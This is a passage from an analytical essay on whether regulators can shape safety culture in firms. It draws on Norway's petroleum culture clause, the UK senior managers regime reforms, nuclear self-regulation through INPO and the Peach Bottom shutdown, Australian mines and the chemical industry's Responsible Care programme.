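The government and both regulators have since set out to halve the burden of the regime while keeping individuals accountable. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and the FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) brought most of its initial changes into effect on 24 April 2026. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that ministers would also remove the certification requirement from statute. Several respondents had told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality, but a small minority argued that the requirement reinforces a culture of accountability below the senior managers.

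In October 2026 the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Firms would still have to check that these employees were competent and suitable. For some senior posts, firms would vet candidates themselves and notify the regulators instead of waiting for approval. The FCA expects these and related changes to cut firms' costs of complying with the regime by about 53%. It accepts that it could have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* said the change might let in unsuitable people. The consultation closes in January 2027, and the changes depend on a bill that was still before the House of Commons in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services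 and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

Under the reforms, named senior managers would still answer for what happens in their area, which is the part of the regime closest to Hopkins's argument. The reforms would remove many of the formal requirements below that level, where the FCA found in 2019 that some firms were making less progress. If the certificates really are a formality, banks will lose little by dropping them. But the regime's influence on ordinary staff would then depend even more on what senior managers reward, check and ignore.

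## Whether the law should name culture

Britain's banking rules already use the word "culture" and make a named senior manager responsible for it. In *Why Regulators Should Stay Away from Safety Culture and Stick to Rules Instead* (2013), Gudela Grote and Johann Weichbrodt think safety regulators should avoid the word, and advise them not to prescribe, monitor or enforce cultural norms and assumptions. They want regulators to concentrate on a firm's safety management system, whose parts are easier to reach and to change. An inspector can read the procedure for isolating a pump, see who signed the last work permit and watch a crew do the job. If the procedure is bad, the firm can rewrite it within a week, whereas changing people's assumptions takes longer.

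Grote and Weichbrodt also think a culture rule could make organisations that do dangerous work less safe. Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *‘Culture’ as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, quote their warning that people who are busy trying to understand and use the concept will neglect "more manifest safety issues". For example, a safety manager who has to run workshops on values has less time to deal with corroded pipes.

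Other critics ask how an inspector could check a rule on culture when researchers can't agree on what culture is. They also ask how a firm could know whether it was complying, and how a regulator could fairly punish a firm for having the wrong culture.

Vagueness alone doesn't rule out a legal requirement. Antonsen and colleagues, in *Regulating the Intangible*, point out that Norway's petroleum rules already required all activities to be "prudent", and that international maritime rules refer to "good seamanship", which is hard to define. But a court can apply the seamanship standard by asking what a competent captain would have done on a particular occasion. A culture would be much harder to judge, because the court would have to establish what hundreds of people usually do and why.

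### Why Norway wrote culture into its rules

Norway offers the best test of Grote and Weichbrodt's advice because its petroleum regulator had already been doing the opposite for a decade when they gave it. The regulator was originally the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, but its safety work moved in 2004 to a separate agency, now called Havtil. For *Culture and Control* (2008), Kringen spent time inside the agency, interviewed its staff and tracked down the former official who had introduced the idea.

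This official had been struck by the investigation of the Chernobyl disaster. The plant had competent staff, fairly robust technology and extensive formal systems, yet its operators ran an experiment they should never have run. The official thought formal systems could fail in the same way in Norway, where the oil industry had "loads of rules and procedures" that nobody followed or even believed they should. The official said airline captains did follow their procedures, because they regarded them as the stored experience of the whole company.

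This is a serious reply to Grote and Weichbrodt. A regulator who inspects only the management system may approve one that exists mainly on paper, and the official wanted to address whatever makes people use the system or ignore it. But the reply is incomplete, because the official also said that the airlines' procedures were better written and possible to follow, and a regulator can order a firm to write better procedures without mentioning culture.

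The drafters considered putting culture in the preface or purpose section of the new rules, but thought both too weak and gave it its own section. From January 2002, companies had to "encourage and promote" a sound health, safety and environment culture, which was meant to help ensure that everyone who took part in petroleum activities took responsibility for all three.

The rules didn't define such a culture. *HSE and Culture*, a brochure that the regulator Havtil wrote to explain the clause, leaves each company to set its own standard. That was normal in Norway, where most petroleum regulation is performance-based. The brochure also quotes the psychologist James Reason, who held that an organisation convinced it has a sound safety culture is almost certainly mistaken. On that view, the regulator would have reason to doubt a company that confidently reported its compliance.

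Officials disagreed from the start about what kind of rule they had made. Kringen found that the ministry expected the agency to enforce the clause like any other, for instance against managers who openly disregarded the rules. The agency's lawyers doubted that it could, because they had no standard for recognising a violation. The agency's general director, Magne Ognedal, described the clause as "more policy than anything else", meant to start a process whose outcome the regulator didn't yet know. Most of the people who had designed the clause left the agency before the new rules were finished, and their successors felt they were starting from scratch.

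### What the companies made of it

The regulator wanted companies to examine how they were run, including their management and working conditions, but many focused on individual workers instead. One official told Antonsen and colleagues about programmes in which employees signed individual contracts and wore T-shirts declaring that they were responsible for safety. Consultants sold culture surveys as all that companies needed to meet the requirement. Another official had expected the clause to be "food for the consultants" and felt vindicated.

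Statoil, the biggest operator on the Norwegian shelf, ran the largest programme. More than 30,000 of its employees and contractors' staff attended a two-day workshop in a Stavanger hotel. The workshop was meant to begin several years of work at their own sites. Kringen reports that the organisers tried to avoid blaming workers and meant the programme to cover managers' decisions too. But it drew heavily on ideas from the American chemical company DuPont, which emphasised individual behaviour. Critics of such programmes mocked the industry's fondness for telling people to hold the handrail on the stairs, since this does nothing to prevent a blowout.

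The clause did not cause all of this activity. Kringen traces Statoil's programme mainly to worsening injury and death figures, and found that other companies only occasionally gave the clause as a decisive reason for their own programmes. In interviews with Antonsen and colleagues, some company staff said the clause had added weight to plans they would have carried out anyway. The clause may have affected what companies called their programmes more than whether they ran them.

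Companies also interpreted the requirement differently. *HSE culture in the petroleum industry* compares two of them and discusses why their interpretations differed. Interpretations also varied within companies, according to Antonsen and colleagues, who cite *An explorative study of health, safety and environment culture* (Høivik, Moen and colleagues, 2009), based on interviews with 31 employees of a single oil company. These differences were hardly disobedience, since the regulator had invited each firm to set its own standard.

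The regulator rewrote the clause in 2011 and dropped the word "everyone", which had encouraged companies to concentrate on individuals. Under the new wording, companies must encourage a sound culture through continuous work to reduce risk and improve health, safety and the environment. Bye and colleagues observe that this reversed the logic of the 2002 clause, in which a good culture was supposed to make people take responsibility. Steady work on risk was now supposed to build a good culture. New guidance added that culture is not an individual quality and that managers' behaviour is a key part of it.

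The revised clause is closer to the argument that belief follows practice. It also gives an inspector more to check, because work to reduce risk leaves evidence. But the more the clause depends on that work, the less the word "culture" adds to it. The correction also took about nine years, and during that time thousands of workers learned that safety culture meant their own attitude.

### Culture in accident reports

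The regulator had an early chance to use the clause after two deaths in 2002. In April, on the drilling rig Byford Dolphin, a 191-kilogram pipe fell about 13 metres through an opening in the deck and killed an engineer working below. The investigators found many broken rules. The opening had no proper cover, the driller had radioed a warning without checking that anyone received it, and the people below were listening to another frequency. Managers and supervisors had known about earlier violations and tacitly accepted them. The investigators concluded that the rig had a bad safety culture.

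Kringen writes that the directorate conceded in its report to the police that neither the clause nor its guidance gave a standard for judging a culture, but maintained that conditions on the rig would still be a breach. The prosecutor then cited the clause, along with many other provisions, in a fine against the rig company. According to Kringen, the clause added nothing legally, because the same facts breached more specific duties, such as supervising work and following up violations, and the directorate mentioned culture to stress how serious the situation was.

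In November, a tank overturned during a lift on BP's Gyda platform and crushed a worker. Investigators counted 18 breaches. The directorate had inspected lifting operations on the platform a few months earlier and pointed out flaws that BP hadn't fixed. According to the investigation report, the extent of the violations indicated a poor safety culture, both offshore and in BP's organisation on land.

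BP objected strongly. One official told Kringen that this remark caused more controversy than the order BP had to obey, and another regretted the energy that went into the argument. BP later ran campaigns on safety culture, and in some of them it told staff to use the handrail. The clause didn't appear in the police report this time.

Bye and colleagues found the reasoning about culture in the Gyda report circular. The investigators treated widespread rule-breaking as evidence of a poor culture, then listed culture among the causes of the rule-breaking. Rule-breaking doesn't prove a poor culture, because it can have other causes. One plausible cause at Gyda was that BP and its drilling contractor had separate procedures, which were hard to find and partly inconsistent, so a crew could break one company's rules while following the other's. Investigators who accept "poor culture" as the explanation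 may never examine the procedures.

Bye and colleagues also suspect that the accident reports encouraged the programmes that disappointed the regulator. A company that read them would take poor culture to mean workers breaking rules, and would respond by training workers to obey. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers studied only five reports, one from before the clause existed, and chose them because officials had mentioned them in interviews. Companies were also running behavioural programmes for other reasons.

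Their interviews show how much damage the word "culture" could do outside the courts. Newspapers reported that the companies involved had poor safety cultures, and one company's share price fell. Trade unions took one report as an insult to their members. A regulator's remark about a company's culture seems to accuse everyone who works there, whereas evidence can settle a dispute over whether a crew left an opening uncovered.

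The regulator became much more cautious. A supervisory director admitted to Kringen that references to culture had been removed from several inspection reports before the agency issued them. In November 2004, gas blew out on the seabed beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform, and most of the more than 260 people on board were evacuated by helicopter. The agency called it one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf and blamed a general failure in Statoil's planning, procedures and assessments. Its investigators were able to describe this organisational failure without mentioning the culture clause, which supports Grote and Weichbrodt's argument.

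### A licence to ask questions

The clause survived because officials found another use for it. Antonsen and colleagues held 21 interviews, eight with the regulator and 13 on the industry side, and studied culture programmes at three oil companies. They found that the regulator had a policy of never basing an order on the clause. One investigation team considered basing an order on it, which delighted a colleague who had never expected those engineers to deal with culture, but the team decided against it.

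Officials used the clause to start conversations they might not otherwise have had. Some told Bye and colleagues that the regulator needs a basis in the rules for all its dealings with companies, and that the clause gave it authority to raise the subject of culture. One official described asking top managers what information on their desks told them how safety was going. The managers couldn't answer, and cited the accident statistics they received once a month. Another complained that safety staff brought chief executives the risk analysis of a valve, when the decisions that mattered most for safety often seemed unrelated to it.

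A chief executive who can't answer these questions may ask for better information. Antonsen and colleagues conclude that the term's vagueness helped because it led both the regulator and the companies to examine matters they would otherwise have ignored. One engineer at the regulator, who had taken a long time to see the point of the clause, now defended it but still hoped the agency would never use it as the legal basis for a decision.

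It is less clear that officials needed this clause to ask the questions. Norwegian companies already had a duty to supervise their operations and improve safety continually, and a regulator could surely have asked a chief executive about accident information on that basis. The word "culture" may still have prompted officials to think of the question.

Kringen's account of the earlier years is also less encouraging. A small group at the agency drafted a guide to help inspectors deal with culture, but abandoned it because it looked so much like a general inspection guide. The group then planned to join at least five to ten inspections in 2006 to bring in a cultural perspective, but none of these joint inspections took place. By 2013, the six officials Bye and colleagues interviewed preferred a newer approach, barrier management, in which a company keeps track of whatever stands between a hazard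 and an accident. Several thought companies found it easier to understand because its demands were concrete.

All six officials said that barrier management had grown partly out of their experience with the culture concept. It covers staffing and management as well as valves, so the wider view had survived in a form that engineers could use. That could count as a success for the clause. But a regulator elsewhere could copy barrier management without first spending ten years on culture, which could be a reason to drop the clause.

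Bye and colleagues report that Karlsen and Valen, who took the harshest view, considered the clause political rhetoric and "window dressing" more than a basis for real regulation. Norway's government wanted its petroleum industry to lead the world in safety, and Karlsen and Valen (2011) noted that the industry still fell short of both the government's expectations and its own reputation. They were right about enforcement, since the regulator stopped using the clause to accuse companies almost as soon as it had begun. Their criticism is unfair to the officials who used the clause to question top managers, although outsiders could see those conversations less easily than the rest of the officials' work.

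### What the interviews leave open

The favourable evidence is mostly people's memories and beliefs. More than a third of the people Antonsen and colleagues interviewed worked for the regulator, so they were judging their own agency's policy. The industry interviewees had developed or run the companies' programmes. None of the 21 did front-line work, although front-line workers had worn the T-shirts, and some of them, such as drillers, could have said whether supervisors had become more willing to hear bad news.

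*How can regulatory authorities improve safety in organizations by influencing safety culture?* describes six links between regulation and accidents. For these links, the interviews provide reasonable evidence that the clause changed how some officials thought, and weaker evidence that it changed what managers discussed. They provide almost no evidence about whether workers believed their managers, whether habits changed, or whether anyone avoided an accident as a result.

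Accident figures alone couldn't show what effect Norway's culture clause had. Norway introduced the clause as part of a complete overhaul of its petroleum safety rules, while companies were also changing their equipment, contractors and training. Any of these changes could have caused a fall in injuries after 2002. Blowouts and explosions are so rare on one country's shelf that several years without one might be luck. Researchers could learn more by comparing Norway with a similar offshore industry whose rules didn't mention culture, and by tracking more frequent warning signs, such as gas leaks. Even then, they would find it hard to separate the clause's effect from that of the rest of Norway's system, in which companies, unions and the regulator cooperate unusually closely.

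Interviews also can't settle Grote and Weichbrodt's worry about distraction, because that would require knowing what the engineers would have worked on if they hadn't been focused on culture. Antonsen and colleagues concede that the excitement over culture may have drawn attention away from design and technical safety.

### The forms other regulators chose

*HSE culture in the petroleum industry* notes that it is still rare for a regulator to require a sound culture explicitly, as Norway's does, though many now refer to safety culture in their work. Nævestad, Hesjevoll and colleagues (2019) reviewed experience in Norwegian petroleum, North American rail and nuclear power, and identified five strategies based on rules and six based on advice. A regulator can therefore take an interest in culture without making it a legal duty. Antonsen and colleagues report that the IAEA takes a middle position,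 advising nuclear regulators not to regulate safety culture as a whole or in detail, but to express their expectations through a general requirement on management systems.

In 2011, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set out its expectations for safety culture in a policy statement rather than a regulation, so it can't fine a company for failing to meet them. The statement lists nine traits of a good nuclear safety culture, one of which is a workplace where people feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. A separate, binding rule forbids employers to retaliate against workers who raise safety concerns. The commission can therefore punish retaliation, which can badly damage a safety culture, without having to prove anything about the company's culture.

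A policy statement is also less secure than a rule, so companies have less reason to count on it lasting. An American agency can generally withdraw a policy statement without the public notice and comment that it needs to change a regulation. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the commission to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale within 18 months.

Canada's nuclear regulator went further in 2018, when it published a document that requires operators of nuclear power plants to foster a safety culture and to assess it at least every five years. The document binds an operator once the regulator makes it part of the operator's licence. An inspector can easily check whether an operator has tried to assess its culture, though how well anyone can do so is a separate problem.

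European Union law makes culture part of the safety management systems that railways must have. A 2016 directive requires train operators and the companies that run the tracks to use these systems to promote a culture of mutual trust, confidence and learning, in which staff are encouraged to contribute to safety. A 2018 regulation also requires them to have a strategy for continually improving their safety culture. This is close to what the IAEA recommends, and it names culture among duties that inspectors already know how to check.

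The Canadian and European rules avoid the worst problem with Norway's clause, because a company can tell whether it has carried out an assessment or written a strategy. But like other rules on management, they let a company file the document and carry on as before. Companies couldn't satisfy Norway's clause by filing a document, but the regulator could hardly enforce it. A regulator that wants the law to name culture could use a broad clause to question senior managers and base any order or fine on a specific duty, such as covering the openings in a deck.

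## The case for outside pressure on firms to regulate themselves

Norwegian officials used their culture clause most effectively when they asked top managers difficult questions and left them to find the answers. Some scholars of regulation have developed a similar general theory. They accept that outsiders can't create a firm's culture, but think outsiders can give its people good reasons to build one and penalise the firm if they don't try.

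### Persuasion backed by penalties

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) took up an old debate over whether regulators should punish or persuade. Punishing every breach antagonises firms that meant to comply, but persuasion alone doesn't work on firms that don't care. Ayres and Braithwaite advised regulators to begin with persuasion and let the firm's response determine the next step. They pictured the options as a pyramid, with most cases ending at the wide base, where an inspector talks to the firm. If the firm won't cooperate, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a fine, then prosecution, and finally revokes the firm's licence. If the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

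A manager who knows the regulator can close the plant has good reason to listen during a friendly visit. The theory therefore depends on the regulator being willing to close a plant and on firms believing that it would.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based regulation fits best where firms differ a good deal and results are hard to measure. Getting staff to report hazards meets both conditions, so it makes sense for the regulator to have each firm work out its own arrangements.

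In *The Open Corporation* (2002), Christine Parker argues that firms that file a plan and ignore it should be made answerable for how they govern themselves. Under this approach, known as meta-regulation, the regulator checks whether the firm's own system for finding and fixing problems works. *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) describes the aim as getting firms to reflect critically on their own performance. An inspector might ask how the firm found out about its last cracked pipe, who decided what to do, and what has changed so that the next crack is found sooner.

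### Hostages of each other

The American nuclear industry is the best-known case of self-regulation under outside pressure. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. The official regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), kept its own inspectors and its legal powers. According to an NRC transcript, an INPO representative told the commission that the industry had "equated safety with compliance with regulation".

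INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant and score it against standards that often go beyond the law. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for such short assignments. If a company won't fix a serious problem, INPO takes the matter to its chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort it can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance hard to get, but by 2007 it had never needed to. Poor performers also face some embarrassment. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session at an annual conference where chief executives see a ranking of the best and worst performers.

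Companies put up with this because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the industry, *Hostages of Each Other*, takes its title from this idea. Rees calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation" and considers it a surprising success.

INPO's figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had each fallen by a factor of seven. But INPO was reporting on its own success and had no comparison group. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and companies had a commercial reason to keep their reactors running.

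### The shutdown of Peach Bottom

The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how far INPO depended on the official regulator. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted it in a letter to the board of the plant's operator, the Philadelphia Electric Company, and a senior executive there forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's team had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive it was concerned about the plant's "culture". A year later, the team returned earlier than usual and put the plant in INPO's lowest category. The company's managers were defensive. After another early visit, in October 1986, INPO raised the plant by one category.

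Meanwhile the NRC was escalating its response, much as Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid describes. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 over operators' errors, and an NRC account mentions their "generally complacent attitude". The agency's executive director asked to meet the company's chief executive, and in November the agency's chairman met the chief executive privately. On 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. People the company later interviewed described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

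INPO had by then been warning the company for more than two years. Even after the shutdown, the company's managers told the NRC that the problems lay mainly at the plant, but the NRC disagreed. In his January 1988 letter, Pate blamed a corporate culture that had developed "from the top down" and that played down or ignored problems. He warned that operators would conclude the company had made them scapegoats. He asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

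These requests mattered because the company now needed the NRC's permission to restart the plant, which made INPO's criticisms very hard to ignore. In a later decision, the NRC cited INPO's report alongside its own inspections and noted that the company's restart plan addressed the findings of both.

By the time Austin forwarded the letter, the company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation. Austin admitted that its earlier reorganisation had failed to change "the attitudes and the environment" at the plant. A letter from the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) shows that the company had a new chief executive by September. By then the NRC (1988) had also imposed its largest civil penalty ever on a utility. The new hires and the change of chief executive fit Schein's observation that changing a badly maladapted culture means replacing many of its people. We can't tell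 from the letters what the remaining operators came to believe. Pate also had an interest in showing that INPO had given ample warning of a scandal that embarrassed the whole industry.

Pressure from the NRC also had a drawback. The company responded partly by adding overseers, including quality inspectors on every shift. Pate thought there were so many overseers that they would weaken the line managers who were supposed to be accountable. The company had tried something similar in late 1986, when it assigned six engineers from General Electric to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them, and Pate thought this probably made their behaviour worse. The engineers didn't improve the culture of the control room, but they were the ones who told the NRC what was going on there, after telling the company's managers had achieved nothing.

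### When the regulator holds back

If INPO's influence depends on the NRC, it is only as reliable as the NRC's willingness to act. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the American watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of giving in to the industry. The title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

A later case supports the watchdog's concern. In autumn 2001, NRC inspectors worried about corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio prepared an emergency order to shut it down. According to SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules*, senior officials held off, partly to avoid hurting the plant's finances. The following February, workers found that corrosive fluid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor vessel's steel. INPO had existed for more than 20 years by then, so peer inspection did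 not guarantee that a company would find such damage in time.

Another weakness is that INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. This probably encourages companies to be frank with their peers, but it also means the public can't tell whether INPO is being tough or lenient. Parker wanted companies to be open to challenge from outsiders, so her theory only partly fits INPO.

Other industries may also find INPO hard to copy. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote many of the oil industry's safety standards, was also its main lobbyist, whereas INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power. One industry representative told the commission that the institute's standards had come to represent the "lowest common denominator", a level almost any company could reach. The commission's co-chairman,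 Bill Reilly, thought the oil industry might create a body like INPO, but only in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). Similarly, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* concludes from the chemical industry's voluntary programme that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

The commission also found evidence that outside conditions affect how safely a company works. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died in American waters at more than four times the rate in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission attributed this to differences in culture and regulation. The comparison doesn't separate the two, and the workforces and wells may also have differed, but it counts against the idea that a company has the same safety culture wherever it operates.

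### Smaller steps

Regulators can also apply much gentler pressure. The strategies in the 2019 review by Nævestad and colleagues range from writing new rules and auditing a firm's safety culture to giving out information and helping firms measure their own culture. Pajunen (2024) describes an auditing-related project at Finland's transport agency, begun in December 2020, that compared the legal requirements for railways' safety management systems with the European rail agency's model of safety culture. It aimed to give the Finnish agency's staff better tools for assessing culture in rail companies.

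Responsive regulation offers a reason to combine rules with advice. The regulator should start with advice, at the base of the enforcement pyramid, and a binding rule gives it something to enforce if the firm ignores that advice. This fits the Swedish transport agency's experience, in which encouragement worked best when combined with a binding requirement.

### What can go down the drain?

In *Governing the gap* (2011), Huising and Silbey observed over six years how pressure on an American research university, which they call Eastern, changed what its staff did. Eastern had more than 500 laboratories and a clean environmental record. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) inspected it for five days and recorded more than 3,000 violations, nearly all minor. The agency's main complaint was that nobody could say who was responsible for what. Facing a fine, the university agreed to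 design a management system for environment, health and safety.

The university's leaders were committed to the system and spent heavily on it, but its written procedures left out much of what people needed to know. One checklist included whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use", but did not define appropriate storage or specify whether five minutes counted as not in use. The university had hired coordinators to keep the laboratories compliant, and scientists expected them to have answers. The specialists who had previously handled safety mostly ignored the coordinators.

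The coordinators began meeting every week to compare problems. One question was what scientists could pour down the sink. Many scientists believed that equipment in the basement would purify whatever they poured away. The coordinators asked scientists, specialists and maintenance staff, and traced the plumbing. They found that one old building once had a treatment facility, and that some buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralise acid. Later renovations had removed some tanks and disconnected others, but scientists had kept their habits when they moved to new laboratories and had taught them to younger colleagues.

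This is the process Schein described, in which a practice that once worked becomes an assumption that newcomers learn. The coordinators found out why people believed what they did, rather than campaigning about values. They then got the university to put a sticker above the sinks listing 11 kinds of substance that could go down the drain. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single list could suit every laboratory. The coordinators agreed, but thought a simple rule would improve compliance overall, and they could adjust it where a laboratory had unusual equipment.

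Huising and Silbey identify three conditions that made this possible. The coordinators knew the EPA would come back, they had plenty of unscheduled time, and their superiors left them alone. The EPA did return, and in the seventh year it declared the university compliant. It accepted that people sometimes broke the rules, because the university now had a way of noticing when they did and responding.

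Outside pressure was therefore only one of three conditions, and an anxious management might easily remove the other two. Senior managers at Eastern didn't notice how the coordinators worked together, and credited the results to talented individuals. Eastern was also a favourable case, with willing leaders and no production targets. Even there, Huising and Silbey (2013) found in *Constructing Consequences for Non-Compliance in Academic Laboratories* that the university shielded its professors from the consequences of breaking the rules.

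### Mistrust in the mines

Two Australian mining companies had a harder time. Gunningham and Sinclair visited 13 of their mines and interviewed 151 people there and 12 in corporate management. One company, which they call Minerals Inc, looked like a model of self-regulation. Its senior managers wanted to do more than the law required. They wrote safety standards for all the company's mines, made each mine run a safety management system, and audited the results. The company's overall record improved. But when Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of its mines on audit results and injury figures, the worst had performed twice as badly as the best, even though all five had the same standards and audits.

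They think mistrust was the main reason. Unlike workers at the two high-ranked mines, those at the three low-ranked mines were deeply suspicious of managers' motives and abilities. Some didn't report incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something". The most junior managers, known as deputies, had risen from the crews and still spent their days with them, so they were reluctant to enforce the system. Several had felt humiliated when a supervisor reprimanded them for putting safety ahead of production.

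At one mine, workers had to fill in a card analysing the hazards at the start of every shift and every new job. Miners readily admitted that they often took a week's worth of cards home and filled them in ahead of time. Workers at another mine with the same rule said that managers gave them no time for the cards and got angry if they stopped work to complete one. Gunningham and Sinclair call this ritualism, or going through the motions. They conclude that management-based regulation may just move the problem from outside the firm to inside it, where head office still has to win over the mines.

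This is a serious objection to the theory, though the evidence has limits. The researchers chose the mines with the companies' help to include both good and bad performers. Poor safety could also have caused the mistrust, since workers have reason to distrust managers who let people get hurt. Some separate evidence suggests that mistrust comes first. Gunningham and Sinclair, in *A Cluster of Mistrust*, cite an investigation of the collapse of the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania, which found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident.

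Minerals Inc is also a case of managers imposing a system on their own staff. The regulator had more influence at the other company, Coal Company, which had left its mines to run themselves. New rules on safety management and a trend towards prosecuting individual managers helped push its head office into setting common standards. This outside pressure produced a programme but little conviction at the top. One corporate leader admitted to losing interest when reading about safety systems, and several mine managers had no confidence that head office could set the standards.

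The best defence of the theory comes from the high-ranked mines, where managers had largely created the trust through deliberate effort. They investigated complaints promptly and told workers the outcome, even when they decided to do nothing. One manager had shut down an entire mine, at great expense, to deal with a safety problem. At another mine, workers took up a programme for observing one another's behaviour. Miners usually resist such programmes as a way of blaming them, but managers had involved a respected group of miners early on, and these miners came to see the programme as their own.

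A regulator could look for these signs, which would extend Parker's approach to each mine as well as head office. An inspector could ask miners in private what happened after their last complaint, or count overdue safety repairs, instead of relying on a good audit score from head office alone.

Adding more pressure is a less convincing reply. Gunningham and Sinclair found that surveillance, audits and discipline could make mistrust worse, and middle managers at Minerals Inc resented these measures as threats to their independence. In *Regulation and the role of trust*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) found a similar problem for inspectors. They studied the New South Wales mines inspectorate, which switched from persuasion to a much tougher approach under political pressure after a mining disaster. They found that persuasion could leave inspectors too close to the industry, but that toughness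 could be just as counterproductive. Ayres and Braithwaite might answer that the inspectorate had jumped from one end of the pyramid to the other. But moving up one step at a time takes good judgement, and workers or managers who already expect the worst may see even a mild step as an attack.

The coordinators at Eastern had time to investigate and were free to argue with their superiors, while many of the miners didn't have time to fill in a card. A regulator could order a mine to give miners paid time to fill in the cards. But miners whose manager has shouted at them for stopping work will probably keep doing it at home until they see that manager stop a job because of what someone wrote on a card.

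## Whether required programmes change work or only paperwork

The miners who filled in a week's worth of hazard cards at home kept perfect records. The view that structure changes culture holds only if such cases are exceptions, because if firms can usually adopt a required programme without changing the work, the change in culture never starts.

Symbolic compliance means adopting the policies and offices that a law asks for while leaving the work unchanged. It doesn't require anyone to lie.

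### Why a firm might keep an empty programme

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often set up departments and procedures because lawmakers, professions and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. People had usually assumed that the purpose was to coordinate work. Meeting the expectation brings legitimacy, which attracts money and protects managers from blame. For example, a company that sends a sick employee to a qualified doctor has behaved properly, whether or not the treatment works.

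A structure that a firm adopts to look respectable may suit its work badly. If a plant bought its safety manual from a consultant, following every page might halt production. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations cope by "decoupling" the structure from the work. They keep the structure, let staff use their own judgement, and avoid looking closely at whether the work matches it. Everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith, so a safety director can sincerely believe in a programme that the night shift ignores.

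Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, showed how courts can come to accept policies and procedures as proof of compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but gave little detail on what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with anti-harassment policies and grievance procedures. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) found that organisations came to treat these structures as signs of compliance, and that courts later did the same. They call this legal endogeneity, because firms' responses to a law shape what judges think the law requires.

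A complaints procedure can work against the people it was meant to protect. In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some cases of harassment by a supervisor. The employer must show that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaint channels it offered. An employee who avoided the company's hotline out of distrust could therefore lose the case.

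*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined a representative sample of federal opinions from the Act's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated the existence of such structures as evidence without examining how they worked. Some of those employers may really have treated their staff better, but the opinions can't show whether they did because they record only what the judge accepted.

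A safety inspector can judge better than a court whether a programme has changed the work, because an inspector can walk round the plant. But management-based rules leave the content of a programme to the firm, so consultants and safety departments decide what a normal programme looks like, and a busy inspector may come to accept their version. This process had begun in the Norwegian oil industry when companies responded to the culture clause with surveys and T-shirts.

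None of this shows that most programmes change only paperwork. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion of Edelman's work, treats the question of when symbolic structures might be effective as open. Research on chemical plants and ships partly answers it.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care, a programme it required all its members to join. The industry hoped to change attitudes as well as equipment. *Voluntary Codes* quotes a description of the Canadian version as "an ethic, an attitude, a method of thinking".

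The American programme contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to set up certain functions and employ certain specialists, but they chose their own targets. To meet the duty to keep reducing waste, a firm could redesign a production line or use less paper in its offices. Each year the chief executive signed the firm's self-assessment. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Unlike INPO in the nuclear industry, the association required no outside checks, and it expelled no member for falling short in the programme's first decade.

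Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

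King and Lenox weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. Since big plants emit more than small ones, they then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

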